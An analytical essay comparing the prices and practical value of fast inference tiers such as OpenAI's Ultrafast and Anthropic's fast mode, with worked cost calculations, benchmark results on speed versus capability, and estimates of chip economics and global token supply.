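OpenAI later added GPT-6.1 Sol to the tier. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, organisations with Ultrafast access can use both models through the API, and customers on eligible plans can use Ultrafast in Codex and ChatGPT Work. In November, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding access to Ultrafast as it released the GPT-6.2 models.

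### Current prices

OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, confirms that GPT-6 Astra costs $60 per million input tokens and $300 per million output tokens on Ultrafast, six times the standard prices of $10 and $50. Ultrafast also costs six times as much for GPT-6.1 Sol, at $12 and $60 instead of $2 and $10.

For Ultrafast on the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI charges three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. It also gives discounts to customers who are willing to wait. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $24 if the customer allows eight hours for the request, $40 at standard speed, $80 in Fast mode and $120 in Ultrafast. The Ultrafast price will rise to $240 in March, ten times the price of the eight-hour option.

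OpenAI introduced Fast mode, its cheaper speed tier, for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed at twice the price (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

Anthropic's fast mode, which also runs the full model, now has the same terms. It originally cost six times the standard rate, for Opus 4.6. Anthropic cut this to twice the standard rate for Opus 4.8 and charges the same multiple for Opus 5.5 and for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Fable 5.2 costs $16 and $80 in fast mode, compared with $8 and $40 at standard speed (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Opus 5.5 in fast mode also costs $8 and $40, so a customer can get either a faster Opus or a stronger model at standard speed for the same price per token.

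The last column of the table shows how much customers pay for extra speed:

premium per unit of extra speed = (price multiple − 1) / (speed multiple − 1)

A value of 1 means that each additional multiple of the standard speed costs one additional standard price.

| Model and tier | Hardware | Highest speed | Output price per million tokens | Price multiple | Premium per unit of extra speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
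| Claude Opus 4.6, fast (February 2026) | not disclosed | 2.5 times standard | no longer offered | 6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast | not disclosed | 2.5 times | $40 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | not disclosed | 2.5 times | $80 | 2 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | not disclosed | 2.5 times | $40 | 2 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras wafers | 14 times, 750 tokens/s | not published | – | – |
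| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast in Codex | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | 8 times | $300 (API price) | 6 | 0.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast in the API | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | 6 times, 300 tokens/s | $300 | 6 | 1.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro, UltraSpeed | GPUs | about 10 times, 1,000 tokens/s | $2.61 | 3 | 0.22 |

Xiaomi's MiMo has the lowest premium, but its price is promotional. All the speeds are maximums, so the premium is higher when a request runs more slowly. For example, if Astra reached only four times its standard speed, the premium would be 1.7.

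### What an hour of waiting costs

A customer can also compare the extra price with the time it saves. Suppose an agent using GPT-6 Astra writes 180,000 tokens, which takes an hour at 50 tokens per second.

| | Standard | Fast | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per user | 50 tokens/s | 125 tokens/s | 300 tokens/s |
| Time spent writing | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Cost of output | $9 | $18 | $54 |
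| Extra cost per hour saved, compared with standard | – | $15 | $54 |

Saving an hour with Ultrafast costs about as much as an hour of a well-paid employee's time. Moving from Fast to Ultrafast costs more per hour saved, at about $154, since it adds $36 to save another 14 minutes.

Long contexts raise these costs because OpenAI applies the multiple to input as well. Suppose the agent writes its 180,000 tokens in 180 steps, and each step also sends 100,000 cached tokens and 1,000 new ones. The job then costs about $29 at standard speed and $173 with Ultrafast, which is $173 per hour saved. Switching speeds during a conversation can also cost more. Anthropic keeps separate caches for fast and standard requests, so a customer who turns on fast mode late in a conversation pays the full uncached price for all the text so far.

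### How providers probably speed up a model on GPUs

Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said how their fast modes work. Anthropic's *Fast mode* mentions only "a faster inference configuration" for the same model. They most likely combine smaller batches with more speculative decoding. Neither technique changes the model's capability, and speculative decoding helps most when batches are small.

Anthropic says that its fast service increases output speed but does not shorten the time to first token. This fits the explanation above, since smaller decode batches and speculative decoding speed up decoding but not prefill. Anthropic also keeps separate caches and usage limits for fast requests, which suggests that these requests go to their own group of servers, where the batches can stay small.

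OpenAI counts Fast and standard requests towards the same limit, but it may move some Fast requests to standard speed if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. OpenAI's *Fast mode* advises customers who send more than a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. This advice would make sense if OpenAI had to assign more servers to small batches as demand grew.

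Using smaller batches alone to increase speed would probably raise costs more than the current premium suggests. Patel and colleagues found that serving DeepSeek R1 2.5 times as fast on B200 GPUs raised the cost per token about sevenfold. A provider that charges twice the standard price must therefore have a cheaper method, a large profit margin on standard tokens, or both. Speculative decoding could be the cheaper method, since it cut the cost of fast tokens by a factor of about 20 in one of Patel and colleagues' tests.

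Ultrafast needs larger gains, and OpenAI attributes some of them to AI. Philippe Tillet, who leads inference at OpenAI, told NVIDIA that Astra can write high-performance kernels for its GPUs. According to OpenAI's July announcement, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote production kernels, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and ran experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. These improvements also make standard service cheaper, so they don't by themselves explain an eightfold difference in speed. OpenAI may also split each copy of Astra across more GPUs, or use a program like TileRT.

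### Why list prices are weak evidence of cost

The price multiples look more like commercial decisions than measurements of cost. Anthropic charges exactly twice the standard rate for several models, and OpenAI does the same in its Fast mode. The extra cost of speed depends on a model's size, its experts and its cache, so it is unlikely to be the same for every model. The Ultrafast price for GPT-6.2 will double on 1 March 2027, and OpenAI set that date months in advance. Anthropic also doubles the input price in fast mode, though it doesn't promise faster prefill.

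The profit on standard tokens is also unknown, so outsiders can't infer from a sixfold price how much more a tier's tokens cost to produce. Suppose a million standard output tokens sell for $50. A tier that charges six times as much would break even at a cost of $300 per million. That is 30 times the standard cost if standard tokens cost $10 per million to produce, but only 7.5 times if they cost $40.

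A fall in the premium for speed can also have several causes. Anthropic went from charging six times its standard price to charging twice its standard price for the same advertised speedup. Better software may have made fast tokens cheaper to produce, but Anthropic may also have accepted a lower profit margin to compete with OpenAI, or found that few customers would pay the original price.

A rough calculation suggests that Astra's Ultrafast price is well above the cost of the hardware. One request running continuously at 300 tokens per second brings in $324 an hour from output alone. If a Blackwell GPU costs $5 an hour, that would pay for 64 of them. TileRT used eight Blackwell GPUs for decode when serving GLM-5.1, a smaller model, one request at a time. OpenAI probably earns a large margin at this price unless Astra needs far more GPUs per request or many of the GPUs reserved for Ultrafast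 sit idle.

### Who pays for speed?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much customers spend on fast tokens, so the evidence on demand is indirect. Huxiu reports that some developers preferred to stay with a smaller, faster model rather than switch to a larger, slower one. Spark's declining use suggests that many others chose the larger model. With the newer tiers, customers no longer have to choose between size and speed, so sales of those tiers would better measure how much people value speed.

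OpenAI's first Ultrafast customers work in coding, commerce, financial research and support. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street said the extra speed made it practical for developers to work alongside the models with more focus. But OpenAI picked these customers partly because their work suited the service, and it chose which comments to publish. Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher who presumably doesn't pay the list price, told Cerebras that tasks which used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to switch to something else (Er quotes the remark in full).

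Anthropic's customers pay extra for fast mode, and subscribers have to buy usage credits for it even if they haven't used up their plan's allowance. Anthropic has still extended the mode to each new flagship and now also offers it for Fable 5.2 through Google's cloud. It probably wouldn't keep reserving capacity for fast requests to its newest models if hardly anyone bought them. Anthropic removed fast mode from Opus 4.7 in July and planned to remove it from Opus 4.8 at the end of November. Demand seems to move quickly to the strongest model available, which is a problem for any chip that takes months to prepare for a new model.

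OpenAI's temporary discount on GPT-6.2 suggests weaker demand at the full price. In August, OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* warned that capacity was limited and asked companies to sign up for news of wider access. Three months later, OpenAI was selling the tier for its newest models at three times the standard price instead of the usual six. If customers had been ready to buy all the available capacity at the full price, OpenAI would have had little reason to offer a discount. But OpenAI may want companies to build products that depend on the speed before the price rises in March.

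The providers recommend fast tokens only for some kinds of work. Anthropic suggests fast mode for live debugging and urgent deadlines, and standard speed for long tasks that an agent does alone. It also leaves fast mode off for business customers until an account owner enables it. Writing for Cerebras, Er expects researchers and engineers to use Ultrafast for the few problems that need their full attention and to keep running routine tasks in parallel at standard speed.

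## When does speed make up for lower capability?

The choice between a faster Opus 5.5 and a stronger Fable 5.2 at the same price per token depends on how the customer would use the extra speed. They could get answers sooner, or wait as long as before and have the model reason for longer or try the task several times.

### A shorter wait

As with Codex-Spark, tokens 14 times as fast don't finish a task 14 times sooner, because the chip doesn't speed up tools or the network. If a share s of the original time stays the same and the rest goes r times as fast, the speedup for the whole task is

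1 / (s + (1 − s)/r)

On 31 July 2026, Cerebras ran GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed and on Ultrafast, which generates tokens up to 14 times as fast. Er reports that Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast with no loss of quality. If token generation was 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the original time went to work that Ultrafast did not speed up. If the increase was less than 14-fold, that share may have been smaller. At 12%, even a chip that generated tokens instantly would finish the tasks less than nine times as fast as standard speed.

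The gain is smaller when tools or people take up more of the time. Alderson, a software developer, estimates that one turn of a coding agent takes about 40 seconds for the model to write, 15 to run tools and 10 for the user to review the result. A model five times as fast shortens the turn from 65 seconds to 33. The last row of the table is a hypothetical agent that spends three quarters of its time waiting for experiments.

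| | Time not sped up | Speedup with tokens 5 times as fast | 14 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval tasks, as estimated above | 12% | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Alderson's coding turn | 38% | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Agent running experiments | 75% | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.33 |

OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast is letting them run several rounds a day. Because Ultrafast shortens only the time the model spends generating text, this can work only if generating text takes up most of the night.

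Cerebras also timed models on all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. Er calls their accuracy comparable.

This comparison is a poor test of the hardware because the two models may write very different numbers of tokens for the same question. If Fable 5 wrote twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have taken twice as long on an equally fast chip. Cerebras also ran the models in different coding tools and on different days. The reported time for Fable 5 is longer than the 72 hours in its test dates, 13–15 July, possibly because Cerebras added up the times of questions that ran in parallel. Running GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed as well, as in the GDPval test, would have avoided most of these problems.

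### When the world doesn't wait

Speed is most valuable when the situation changes while the model is working. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six types of video game, including Snake and Tetris. It compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that only picks from a list of options and takes about half a second. When the game paused for each response, Sol did better in five of the six types. When the game kept running, Sol's average score fell to 1.5 out of 100, while Jev scored 13.5.

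Speed alone was not enough. The best model in the test, StartLux 27B, took 0.8 seconds per response and scored 16.6. A smaller version was three times as fast but scored only 12.2, and another fast model scored 1.7. A fast version of Xiaomi's MiMo took 1.6 seconds and scored 6.0. A chip 14 times as fast would cut Sol's response time to about 1.4 seconds at best, still more than twice Jev's.

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) studies programs that keep acting on a model's last answer until the next one arrives. One such program has to pause a call recording while a customer reads out card details. If the right decision changes every 10 seconds and each answer takes 3 seconds, the program does the wrong thing 30% of the time, even if the model is always right. The last column shows the share of time the right decision was in effect, averaged over situations that change at different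 speeds.

| | Correct answers, ignoring time | Time with the right decision in effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Astra, low reasoning | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| OpenAI's Terra, low reasoning | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| OpenAI's Terra, no reasoning | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| OpenAI's Luna, low reasoning | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| OpenAI's Luna, no reasoning | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | 62.4% | 58.5% |

Astra was almost never wrong, but its answers came too late, so Jev did better overall despite being wrong far more often. Speed did not always make up for mistakes, however. Switching off reasoning made both Terra and Luna faster. Terra did slightly better because it still got most answers right, but Luna made so many more mistakes that it did much worse.

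In both studies a fast model did best with help from a slow one. When Astra corrected the answers of a fast decision model, the right decision was in effect 69.5% of the time, the highest figure in the study. Pan and colleagues had Sol study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev, which raised Jev's average score from 13.5 to 24.2. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025), which used simulated trading and a fighting game, also found that results depend on both quality and response time.

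### More reasoning in the same time

The broadest data on accuracy and time come from Epoch AI, which measured how long models took to answer questions on three benchmarks. It ran all the tests in 2025, on models released no later than May of that year. On each benchmark, Epoch AI looked only at the models that no other model beat on both speed and accuracy. Among these, the slower models made fewer errors, and the pattern was regular enough for Epoch AI to estimate how much more time a model with half the error rate took.

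| | Increase in time that halves the error rate | 90% interval | Errors left with 10 times the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 6.0 times | 5.3–11.3 | 41% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 times | 1.5–2.4 | 5% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 2.8 times | 2.4–3.3 | 21% |

The last column is calculated from the first. Ten times as much time is enough for 4.3 halvings on MATH Level 5 but only 1.3 on GPQA Diamond. Each relationship is based on only 8 to 12 models.

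Epoch AI compared different models, and many of the slower ones were also larger or newer, so its results don't show that a chip ten times as fast could remove 95% of any model's errors in mathematics. The data also include several pairs of results for the same model at two reasoning settings, which are a better guide. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3-mini took 3.5 times as long on its high setting as on medium, and its accuracy rose from 74% to 77%, compared with the 84% that the relationship across models would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 77% whether it spent 113 or 164 seconds per question.

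Extra reasoning helped more in mathematics than in science. On the mock AIME, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 64% to 77% when it took 1.6 times as long. Science questions probably depend more on knowledge, which a model can't gain by thinking longer.

These were single questions without tools. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a fixed time limit. It compared six versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same hardware. The models played text adventure games, in which each move is a short command. The researchers varied the game's response time from no delay to about 50 seconds.

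When a game responded at once, the 8-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 32-billion one because it could make more moves. When a game took 50 seconds to respond, the largest model did best in all four games. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer did worse than larger ones at every delay, so their speed never made up for their lower capability.

Suppose a small model playing a game needs 1 second per move, a large one needs 4, and both have 10 minutes. If the game responds instantly, the small model makes 600 moves and the large one 150. If the game takes 50 seconds to respond to each move, they make about 12 and 11, so the quality of each move matters much more than the number.

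The same reasoning implies that faster chips can reduce the advantage of small models. If the game takes 2 seconds to respond, the small model in this example makes twice as many moves as the large one. If a new chip runs both models ten times as fast, the small one makes only 14% more moves than the large one, because both now spend most of their time waiting for the game.

Speed can also help a model finish before a deadline. Ma and colleagues gave models three quarters of the time they normally needed for a set of mathematics problems and told them to keep track of the time. GPT-5.1 finished only 34% of the problems in time, though it got all of those right. Faster hardware would have let it finish more problems without changing how it reasoned.

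### More attempts in the same time

A fast model can also try again when it fails. Suppose a slow model completes a task 80% of the time and takes 10 minutes, while a fast one completes it 60% of the time and takes 1 minute. Each attempt then needs c minutes of checking. If attempts are independent and the check is always right, a model that takes T minutes and succeeds with probability p needs on average

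(T + c)/p

minutes to produce a correct result.

| Checking time per attempt | Slow model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 min | 1.7 min |
| 5 minutes | 18.8 min | 10 min |
| 26 minutes | 45 min | 45 min |
| 60 minutes | 87.5 min | 101.7 min |

The fast model is the better choice when checking takes less than 26 minutes. It is therefore better suited to tasks with automatic tests, such as many programming tasks, than to a long contract that a lawyer has to read.

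The calculation gives a minute of waiting the same weight as a minute of checking, but waiting often matters less because a person can do something else while the model works. If only checking time counts, the slow model is always better, since it needs an average of 1.25 checks per correct result, compared with 1.67 for the fast one.

Failures also tend to repeat, because a model that misunderstands a task once will probably misunderstand it again. Suppose the fast model can never complete a quarter of the tasks but has an 80% chance of completing each of the others on any attempt. Its overall success rate on the first attempt is still 60%. After it fails a task once, its chance of success on the next attempt is 30%, and after two failures it is 9%.

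In the extreme case, the fast model always fails on the same 40% of tasks, so retrying is useless. Using the fast model first and passing its failures to the slow model may still save time. If the slow model can do everything the fast one can, this approach completes 80% of tasks in an average of 5 + 1.4c minutes per task, compared with 10 + c for the slow model alone. It therefore saves time only if each check takes less than 12.5 minutes.

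If the check misses 10% of wrong results, 6.3% of the results that pass are wrong with the fast model and 2.4% with the slow one. When each check takes 5 minutes, the fast model still delivers a result about 9 minutes sooner on average. But if each missed error takes more than about four hours to fix, the slow model is the better choice.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results depend on the check. Five low-priced models each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems, giving 500 sets of three. In 457 of those sets, at least one program was correct.

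| | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 419 |
| Three attempts, the same model picks one | 376 |
| The same, but with the first program as a fallback if the model picks none | 437 |
| Three attempts, the program that passes the most public examples wins | 453 |

When the model chose among three attempts, the results were worse than with a single attempt, mostly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Running the programs on the examples supplied with each problem cost less and identified almost every correct program.

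Retrying is harder for agents, because an agent may send an email or delete a file before it fails. Yang and colleagues therefore had models draft several plans and carry out only one. This did not raise average success on either of two agent benchmarks, though some models failed to produce any usable plans.

Extra attempts rarely let a weaker model match a stronger one. Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, solved 95% of the mathematics problems, compared with 87% for the best low-priced model at its best setting. On tasks in everyday apps, it completed 93%, compared with 51%. Programming was the exception, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the low-priced models, solved 99% of the problems on its first attempt. Yang and colleagues limited tokens and measured cost rather than time, so their results don't show which model would do better under a time limit on a very fast chip.

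### Do mistakes cost more than waiting?

Goedecke tried Codex-Spark and didn't like it. He found that it got confused and misused tools in ways the full model never would. He argues that six times the speed is not worth having if it brings 20% more mistakes, because users spend most of their time dealing with mistakes rather than waiting.

His own figures don't quite support this. Suppose a user spends w minutes waiting for the slow model and m minutes dealing with its mistakes. With the fast model, these become w/6 and 1.2m. The fast model saves time overall unless m is more than about four times w, which means mistakes have to take up more than about 80% of the user's time with the slow model, not just most of it.

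Goedecke's conclusion about Spark is easier to defend than his example. Spark failed about 1.8 times as many Terminal-Bench tasks as the full model. If the time spent on mistakes rises by as much, a sixfold speedup loses time overall for anyone who already spends longer on mistakes than on waiting. The decline in Spark's use also fits his view. His example is the coding tool Cursor, which lost attention around the time it released a faster, slightly weaker model, but he concedes that a popular rival explains much of that.

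Alderson had the opposite experience, going back from Claude Fable to the older Opus because Fable was too slow and its safety filters often interrupted work. Alderson agrees that choosing a faster model made little sense when only a few large ones were good enough, because users had to use the time they saved to redo broken work, but thinks models at about the level of Opus 4.6 are now "smart enough" for most everyday work. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since a user can reasonably prefer the stronger model for a task that a fast one often gets wrong, and the faster model for a task that both nearly always get right.

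Ben Thompson of Stratechery argues that speed matters mainly while a person is waiting. He expects it to be valuable for voice assistants and wearable devices, but thinks its value for coding is temporary because it depends on people directing and checking the work. Once agents work without people, he argues, overnight jobs won't need to run quickly, and memory for the agent's long history will matter more than speed.

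Speed matters less for separate tasks that can run side by side. If a company has 1,000 documents to classify by morning, it can run many slow copies of a model at once and has no reason to pay extra for speed. Speed matters more when each task depends on the result of the last one, because a delay then holds up the whole project even if nobody is watching. It also mattered in the tests with running games and live decisions, although no person was waiting for the model. OpenAI gives similar uses for Ultrafast, such as finding the cause of an ongoing outage.

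OpenAI argues more directly for speed in agents, saying that delays can compound over many steps. Strictly, the delays add up rather than compound. A task with 200 steps takes 33 minutes at 10 seconds per step and less than 7 minutes at 2 seconds per step.

As tasks get longer, the time lost to errors grows faster than the time lost to slow steps. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 82% of 200-step tasks. At 99% per step, it completes only 13%. Suppose the more reliable agent takes 10 seconds per step, the less reliable one takes 2, and both have to start again if the finished result is wrong. The slower agent needs 41 minutes on average to succeed and the faster one needs 50, even if checking the result takes no time.

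Real agents notice and correct many of their mistakes, which makes the difference smaller. Still, in the tests by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5.5 led the low-priced models by much more on agent tasks than on mathematics. OpenAI's argument therefore supports running the same model faster, as Ultrafast does, but only weakly supports replacing it with a less capable one.

### How much do customers value speed?

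Erdil estimated the value of speed from the behaviour of companies that sold access to AI models in 2024. The estimate assumes that the value of a token to a customer is proportional to

(tokens per second)^α

and that customers choose the speed that gives them the most value per dollar. To match the speeds that companies actually offered, α had to be about 3. Customers would then pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed.

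That can't be true of most customers at today's speeds. If α were 3, tokens at 2.5 times the speed would be worth almost 16 times as much, but OpenAI and Anthropic charge only twice as much for them, so everyone who could afford the fast modes would use them all the time. Even with α = 1, a customer would be just as happy with GPT-6 Astra on Ultrafast, at six times the speed and price, as at standard speed. The temporary discount on Ultrafast for the GPT-6.2 models suggests that many customers value the extra speed less than that.

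The estimate may still have been reasonable for 2024, when the models in Erdil's comparison typically ran at 150 tokens per second or less and people read most of the output. Alderson finds output below 50 tokens per second increasingly slow, can just about keep up with 100, and finds more than 200 almost unnerving. For text that people read, extra speed is probably worth a lot up to about 100 tokens per second and much less beyond that. Reading speed doesn't limit the value of faster reasoning by an agent, but Alderson expects tools and people to limit demand for speed there too. Alderson also had not met anyone who used OpenAI's or Anthropic's fast modes for daily work, and attributed this to their price.

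## Do these chips make the strongest models cheaper and easier to get?

High prices keep many people from using the fast modes, and running a strong model in an agent all day is expensive even at standard speed. Specialised chips could lower the cost of each token. They could also increase the number of tokens the world's data centres can generate, which matters because a company short of chips or electricity may ration its best models whatever they cost to run.

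### What makes up the cost of a token

A provider's cost per token is

(H + E + D) / (R × U)

where H is the yearly cost of the chips and the data centre around them, E is the yearly cost of electricity, and D is one year's share of the cost of designing the chip. R is the number of tokens the chips could generate in a year without a pause, and U is the share of the time they are in use.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* models a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of GB200 racks and puts its total cost at $8.5 million a year per megawatt. Servers make up 60% of that, and electricity only about 7%, at an assumed price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

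Suppose a company designs a chip that is as fast as the GPU and costs as much to buy, but uses half the power. The table compares the yearly cost of generating the same number of tokens with each chip. It assumes that halving the power also halves the cost of the network, the buildings and maintenance, which is generous to the new chip. According to *OpenAI's First Custom AI Chip 'Jalapeño' Built With Broadcom* (Mitchell, 2026), a complex processor can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so the table uses $500 million, spread over 100 megawatts of the new chips for five years.

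| Yearly cost | 1 megawatt of GPUs | Half a megawatt of new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |
| Network, buildings and other equipment | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Electricity | $0.6 million | $0.3 million |
| Other running costs | $0.3 million | $0.15 million |
| Chip design | included in the price | $0.5 million |
| Total | $8.5 million | $7.3 million |

The new chip halves the power per token but lowers the cost by only 14%. If the company installed a gigawatt of these chips instead of 100 megawatts, the design cost per token would fall almost to zero and the saving would rise to 19%.

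A saving of this size can easily disappear if the new chips sit idle more than GPUs do. If GPUs are in use 70% of the time and the new chips only 60%, perhaps because the new chips suit fewer kinds of work, tokens from both cost the same. A short working life would raise costs even more. Epoch AI calculates that if the servers and network lasted only three years, the yearly cost of the whole site would rise from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion.

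NVIDIA's own chips also show a larger improvement in power efficiency than in cost. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. At speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin generates roughly twice as many tokens per megawatt as previous-generation GPUs, but the GB200's tokens cost only about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's.

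A specialised chip can lower costs more if it is also cheaper to buy. AI News (2026) puts NVIDIA's profit margin on its high-end processors at about 75%. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Bernstein calculates that the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks at a margin of around 50%, which is more typical of custom chips. TechSpot reports a claim by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, that OpenAI's Jalapeño can improve costs by roughly 50% over standard GPUs. That may be true of older GPUs, but SemiAnalysis found that Jalapeño performs about as well per dollar as NVIDIA's Rubin, before any gain from speculative decoding.

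Saving power is worth much more to a company that can't get more of it. Shan and colleagues explain that an operator can install GPUs far sooner than a utility can extend the grid. A site with a fixed supply of 100 megawatts can produce twice as many tokens with chips that use half as much energy per token, even if each token costs almost as much as before. Such chips may therefore help more by letting more people use a model than by lowering its price.

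### How much of the fall in prices comes from hardware?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of a given level of capability falls. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, multiplied it by the cheapest price any provider charged, and fitted the equation

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

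The coefficient c measures how fast the price falls for models with the same score. Among models that offered the best score for their price between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so providers can't charge much more for it than it costs them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attributed the slower fall in open-weight prices to technical progress, and the rest of the trend to competition. They then divided the technical part by the improvement in hardware, using an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year.

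| Factor by which the price falls each year | GPQA Diamond (science) | Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Better models and software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All causes multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

A task that cost $100 would cost $70 a year later if only hardware got cheaper, and about $31 if only models and software improved. The combined effect is very uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval for the yearly fall in price runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, and for software engineering there is too little data to be sure that prices fell at all.

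The hardware figure is probably too low for recent inference hardware, because it reflects a general trend in GPUs. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, report that a GB300's best throughput is about 17 times an H100's when both use 8-bit numbers, and that a GB300 costs about 70% more to own. That is ten times the throughput per dollar in about three years, or slightly more than doubling each year. Three software improvements also raised throughput on the same B300 GPU from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second: spreading the experts over many GPUs, separating prefill from decode, and multi-token prediction.

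Specialised chips can't reduce the number of parameters needed for a given capability, which is the other large source of savings. In an earlier version of their study, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues distinguished methods that reduce the number of active parameters, such as distillation, from methods that reduce the cost of running each parameter. A new chip only reduces the cost per parameter, while a better small model makes the same capability cheaper on every chip.

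Models can also learn to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, a rate of decline of about fivefold a year.

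The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that newer models gain much of their ability by writing more, so every use of them will stay expensive. Epoch AI replied that a task that costs $50,000 at first might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. It concedes that the trend could slow, because a model may need some minimum size to work well as an agent, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

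Prices for models below the frontier have kept falling in 2026. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that family, by 80% to $1.20 per million output tokens. It says Luna matches the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. That would be a 17-fold fall in a year, faster than in either study, though OpenAI didn't say which tasks it compared.

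OpenAI credited the cut to better models and software, and Jalapeño was not yet in service. The improvements that OpenAI quantified would lower the cost of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol by about 30% in total. Unless Luna gained far more, a good part of the 80% cut must have come from savings that OpenAI didn't describe or from a lower profit margin.

The strongest models have not become cheaper in the same way. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $25 per million output tokens. A year later it charged $40 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's price for its flagship rose from $30 for GPT-5.5 in April to $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. List prices also don't reflect the growing number of tokens that models use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If a chip halves the cost of each token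 but developers use twice as many tokens to get a better result, the best result costs the same as before.

### Is the world running out of tokens?

In May 2026, Epoch AI asked whether data centres could keep up with demand. It estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could together generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on prompt length. The estimate assumes that all of these GPUs run only Kimi K2.6, at 35 tokens per second or more for each user, and corrects for losses that Epoch AI inferred from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX results.

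To estimate demand, Epoch AI looked at the heaviest users. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day used it as heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

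Supply grows by a factor of 3.4 a year in this model, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown by a factor of about 10 a year. The ratio of supply to demand therefore falls almost threefold each year. The table shows how long demand would take to overtake supply if both trends continued.

| Prompt length | Supply (output tokens per second) | Time until a shortage, with low demand | With high demand |
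|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10 months | already short by a factor of 8 |

Epoch AI concludes that a "compute crunch" is probably near, especially for agents with long contexts. Tokens from large models would become more expensive, and providers would keep those models for work that justifies the price, such as programming. Everyday users would move to smaller models, but these are improving so quickly that they would soon match today's strongest models.

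Some of the assumptions make supply look too high, because companies also need GPUs for training and Epoch AI thinks that leading closed models such as GPT-5.5 are considerably larger than Kimi K2.6. Another makes supply look too low, because it assumes that the model processes every prompt from the beginning, while a real coding agent can take almost all of its input from a cache. The estimate for prompts of 128,000 tokens, which matters most for the conclusion, is therefore probably too pessimistic. The growth in demand is also uncertain, because providers count tokens from small and large models together.

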